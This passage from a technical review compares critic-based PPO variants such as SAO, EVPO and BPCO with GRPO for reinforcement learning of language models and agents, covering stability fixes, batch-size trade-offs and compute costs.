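| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
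| 1,000 tokens | below $10^{-22}$ | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.51 |

As responses get longer, the weight approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ sets how much the policy relies on the critic. A small $\alpha$ means heavy bootstrapping. VAPO combines this rule with DAPO's higher clipping limit and token-level loss, VC-PPO's two repairs, extra imitation of successful responses and GRPO's group sampling. Its success shows that a critic can work in long reasoning, but with so many changes combined, it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

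### Waiting for the slowest rollout

Agent tasks gave developers new reasons to want a critic. An agent may make dozens of tool calls, and some of its rollouts take far longer than others. GRPO can't compute an advantage until the whole group has finished. If one rollout in ten is very slow, a group of eight contains at least one slow rollout 57% of the time. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps changing while the finished rollouts wait, so they become more off-policy. GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether the token belongs to the search that found the answer or to one that found nothing useful. With a critic, one rollout per prompt is enough, and each token can get its own advantage.

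Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built a method around this idea. SAO, as they call it, samples one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. It uses VAPO's adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 1.5$, and several further measures keep training stable:

- SAO ignores every token whose importance ratio is outside a fixed range, 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs. PPO ignores such a token only when the update would push the ratio further out. The rule resembles IcePop, but SAO takes the old probabilities directly from the inference engine, so a single ratio covers both software mismatch and old weights.
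- The critic gets two updates for each update of the policy, which helps it keep up with the policy's changes.
- During reinforcement learning, the critic's attention layers stay frozen, because their gradients were unstable.
- GAE skips the text that tools return. It compares the prediction at the last token of one action with the prediction at the first token of the next.
- Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on much more data than before.

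The SAO experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Each batch had 128 rollouts, which for GRPO meant 16 prompts with eight rollouts each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
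| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Most of SAO's improvement over GRPO came from the masking, which needs no critic. Masking accounts for 9.3 of the 13.1 points on AIME 2025 and for 65% to 80% of the gap on the other benchmarks. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores are the last ones before the collapse, so masking helped largely by letting training continue. SAO and GRPO with masking were about level until roughly step 400, when SAO pulled ahead. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the model solved 23.0% of problems before training, 27.0% after GRPO with masking and 29.8% after SAO.

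The critic mattered for training on single rollouts. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 79.8%, slightly lower than before training. But a critic alone doesn't prevent collapse, since VAPO broke down after about 90 steps without the masking. The evidence for the smaller fixes is mixed. Training the whole critic instead of freezing its attention layers lowered the AIME score by 6.7 points but the BeyondAIME score by only 0.3.

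Hou and colleagues also tried giving all tokens in a turn the same advantage, which one might expect to reduce noise. After 400 steps, the better of two such versions scored 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% when each token had its own advantage.

SAO was part of the agent training for GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. This is good evidence that the method works at scale, but it doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because the controlled comparisons all used the 30-billion-parameter model.

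### Starting with an untrained critic

SAO depends on a pretrained critic that its developers have not released. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method without that pretrained critic. They initialized their critic as a copy of Qwen3-4B, the model they were training, and trained it for ten steps before the first policy update. Its explained variance was then about −3 on ordinary mathematics problems and −5 on problems where the model could use a Python tool, far worse than a constant guess.

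They solve this by beginning with groups and switching to single rollouts later. At first, the model answers each prompt eight times, and the policy learns from GRPO's advantages. The critic learns to predict each reward minus the group's mean, so it can't reduce its error merely by recognizing hard prompts. Training switches once the critic has, for ten steps in a row, accounted for more than 20% of the variation within groups and ordered more than 65% of right–wrong pairs correctly. If that never happens, training switches after 150 steps. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, in percent.

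| Method | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Single rollouts from the start | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Groups first, then single rollouts | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Without pretraining, single rollouts greatly slowed early progress in both settings. They overtook GRPO only with the Python tool. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic is more useful there because it can separate a good plan from a bad tool call, whereas a group's mean is already an adequate baseline for a single written solution. That is plausible, but the final lead of 1.4 points is small enough to be due to chance.

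Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use explained variance to decide batch by batch whether to trust the critic. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true values around their mean and $N$ the variance that comes from chance in the rest of the rollout. If the errors are independent of everything else, the advantages have variance $N + P_A$ with the critic as baseline and $N + P_B$ with the mean reward, and

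$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + N}.$$

A positive explained variance therefore means that the critic is the less noisy baseline. EVPO computes explained variance separately for each prompt's group, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts. When the value is zero or negative, EVPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline.

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, PPO succeeded in 31% of attempts, GRPO in 16% and EVPO in 60%. PPO also beat GRPO on a second grid game and a simulated shopping site. On mathematics, PPO and GRPO were nearly equal: PPO scored 37.3%, GRPO 37.9% and EVPO 41.6%. Each test had only 32 tasks and scored each method at its best checkpoint, so the mathematics result is weak evidence. The large gaps on the games fit the pattern that critics help most when a task has many separate decisions. EVPO still needs both a critic and groups, so it saves neither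 memory nor waiting time.

### Building a critic one repair at a time

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested the parts of a critic recipe in sequence. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 1,460-problem stability test from the work on FP16 and DPPO. Their method, BPCO, came out of six steps:

1. They replaced PPO's clipping with DPPO's limit on the change in probability. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO collapsed and DPPO was stable. At $\lambda = 0.99$, DPPO became unstable too, so they used that setting as a stress test for the next repairs.
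2. They bounded the critic's predictions. An ordinary critic can output any number, even when rewards only run from 0 to 1. If it predicts 1.3, a correct answer gets a negative advantage. BPCO passes the raw output $z$ through an arctangent, $V = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z$, which always lies between 0 and 1. This made training stable at $\lambda = 0.99$.
3. They trained the critic on final rewards, as VC-PPO does. With $\lambda = 0.99$ in the target, explained variance had quickly approached 1 while the policy was still unstable, because the target consisted largely of the critic's own predictions.
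4. They stopped normalizing advantages over the batch. As a model masters its problems, the advantages should shrink and the updates fade out. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation prevents this, and subtracting the batch mean can make a small positive advantage negative. Without normalization, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, was higher.
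5. They showed the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees. The answer is fixed for each prompt, so the baseline stays unbiased. The model learned faster but also began to overfit earlier.
6. They adopted VAPO's adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$. A fixed value of 0.99 learned the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 then declined. A value of 1 avoided the decline but was slower. The adaptive rule was the best compromise.

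Fitting 1,460 problems tests stability more than useful learning, so Qi and colleagues also ran larger comparisons. They tested BPCO against Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and against a critic recipe with the repairs from VC-PPO and VAPO. All methods used DPPO's limit and the same number of rollouts. On about 40,000 mathematics problems, BPCO did better than both with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, it beat Dr. GRPO on the post-trained version and tied with it on the base version. On open-ended questions graded against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

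BPCO differed from the other critic recipe only in its bounded predictions and unnormalized advantages, and it consistently performed better, which is good evidence for the two changes as a pair. When the researchers reversed them one at a time on the larger dataset, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered accuracy, while restoring normalization made only a modest difference. The comparison with Dr. GRPO is less complete because it used equal numbers of rollouts but, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, did not count the critic's additional compute and memory.

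*Start Classifying* (2026) keeps predictions in range in another way. Its critic assigns probabilities to 101 possible values and uses their probability-weighted average as the prediction. The training target spreads some probability to values next to the correct one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method averaged 18.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.9% for PPO and 16.0% for DAPO. An ordinary critic had overestimated the value of solutions that were likely to fail, which made the penalties for failure too large.

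### Noise, bias and batch size

Each comparison so far used essentially one batch size, but which method wins can depend on batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO across batch sizes in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same masked policy objective, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages.

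Their explanation starts from the direction of the gradient, because optimizers such as Adam largely ignore its size. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one. It is 1 if the method points the right way on average and lower if a flawed critic biases it. Let $\nu$ be the noise scale, the variance of the gradient from a single rollout divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With $B$ rollouts per update, the expected cosine is approximately

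$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term $\nu/B$ but can't raise the result above $c$. Suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. PPO with heavy bootstrapping might have $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, and PPO with light bootstrapping $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$. The formula then gives these cosines:

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
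|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Write $k$ for the square of GRPO's $c$ divided by PPO's. GRPO then overtakes PPO at the batch size

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - k\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{k - 1}.$$

In this example, the crossover is at about 4,300 rollouts against heavy bootstrapping and 16,500 against light bootstrapping. Longer tasks should raise it. With a single bounded reward at the end, the upper bound on the variance grows in proportion to the number of actions, so a long task can need a much larger batch to average out the noise.

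Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. In HalfCheetah, a running robot, the predicted cosines had a median error of 0.003, and GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. In Pendulum, a simpler task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 with 5 actions to 256 with 25 and 65,536 with 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size.

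The language model runs followed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B trained as a terminal agent, which completes tasks by typing commands over up to 64 turns. The table gives average test scores in percent. A smaller $\alpha$ means heavier bootstrapping.

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
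|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agent, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agent, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

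In mathematics, PPO led by more than one point only at very small batch sizes, which few developers would use. For the terminal agent, it led by several points at ordinary batch sizes, such as SAO's 128. Heavy bootstrapping stopped helping first, as the formula predicts.

The mathematics scores are averages over three training seeds, but each terminal score comes from a single training run. The eight evaluations of that run measure noise in the test, not variation between runs. If that variation were about 2 points, as Li found for other methods, a lead of 5.9 points would be about two standard errors. Both versions of PPO also led at both smaller batch sizes, which is some evidence that the lead is not due to chance.

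The critic may also not explain all of PPO's lead, because at a batch size of 128, PPO trained on 128 different tasks while GRPO trained on 8 tasks with 16 attempts each. Wei and colleagues found that group size had little effect on the gradient's direction in mathematics and the control tasks, but they did not measure this for the terminal agent.

Most of the critic's benefit doesn't seem to come from bootstrapping. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, was within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size. A better-informed critic didn't help much either. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer and solution. By the last token, it explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for a critic without them, but validation accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points. Qi and colleagues had seen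 clearer gains from reference answers, so the value of showing them to the critic probably depends on the data and the model.

### The bill in GPU-hours

A critic is attractive for agents mainly because it can reduce the number of rollouts needed. With 128 rollouts per update, PPO scored 33.8% on the terminal tasks in an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. These figures exclude the roughly 50 GPU-hours used to pretrain the critic once for all the PPO runs. With pretraining included, a single PPO run would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. The earlier caution about single training runs also applies here.

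At 2,048 rollouts per update the order reversed, and GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less compute because it had no critic to train. A critic therefore helps a developer with a small budget a good deal, but it adds little for one who wants the best final score and can run large batches, at least on tasks of this length.

The case for a critic is stronger when the environment takes a lot of compute or money to run. Generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours in the terminal runs, and that estimate excludes processor time for the sandboxes in which the agents work. Fees for tools or for a language model that grades the results would also grow with the number of rollouts. The critic's memory use weakens the case. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 GB, including its optimizer, and a smaller batch doesn't reduce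 that.

### What open-weight developers use

GLM-5.2's agent training is the clearest case of a return to critics among large open-weight models. ByteDance also used VC-PPO for an internal model, which scored 74% on AIME. The other main open-weight developers used no critic in their 2025 recipes: DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, Alibaba used GSPO for its updated Qwen3 models, MiniMax used CISPO for M1, and Moonshot used a variant of policy mirror descent for Kimi k1.5. These recipes predate SAO and BPCO, so they are a poor guide to how the same companies train their newest models.
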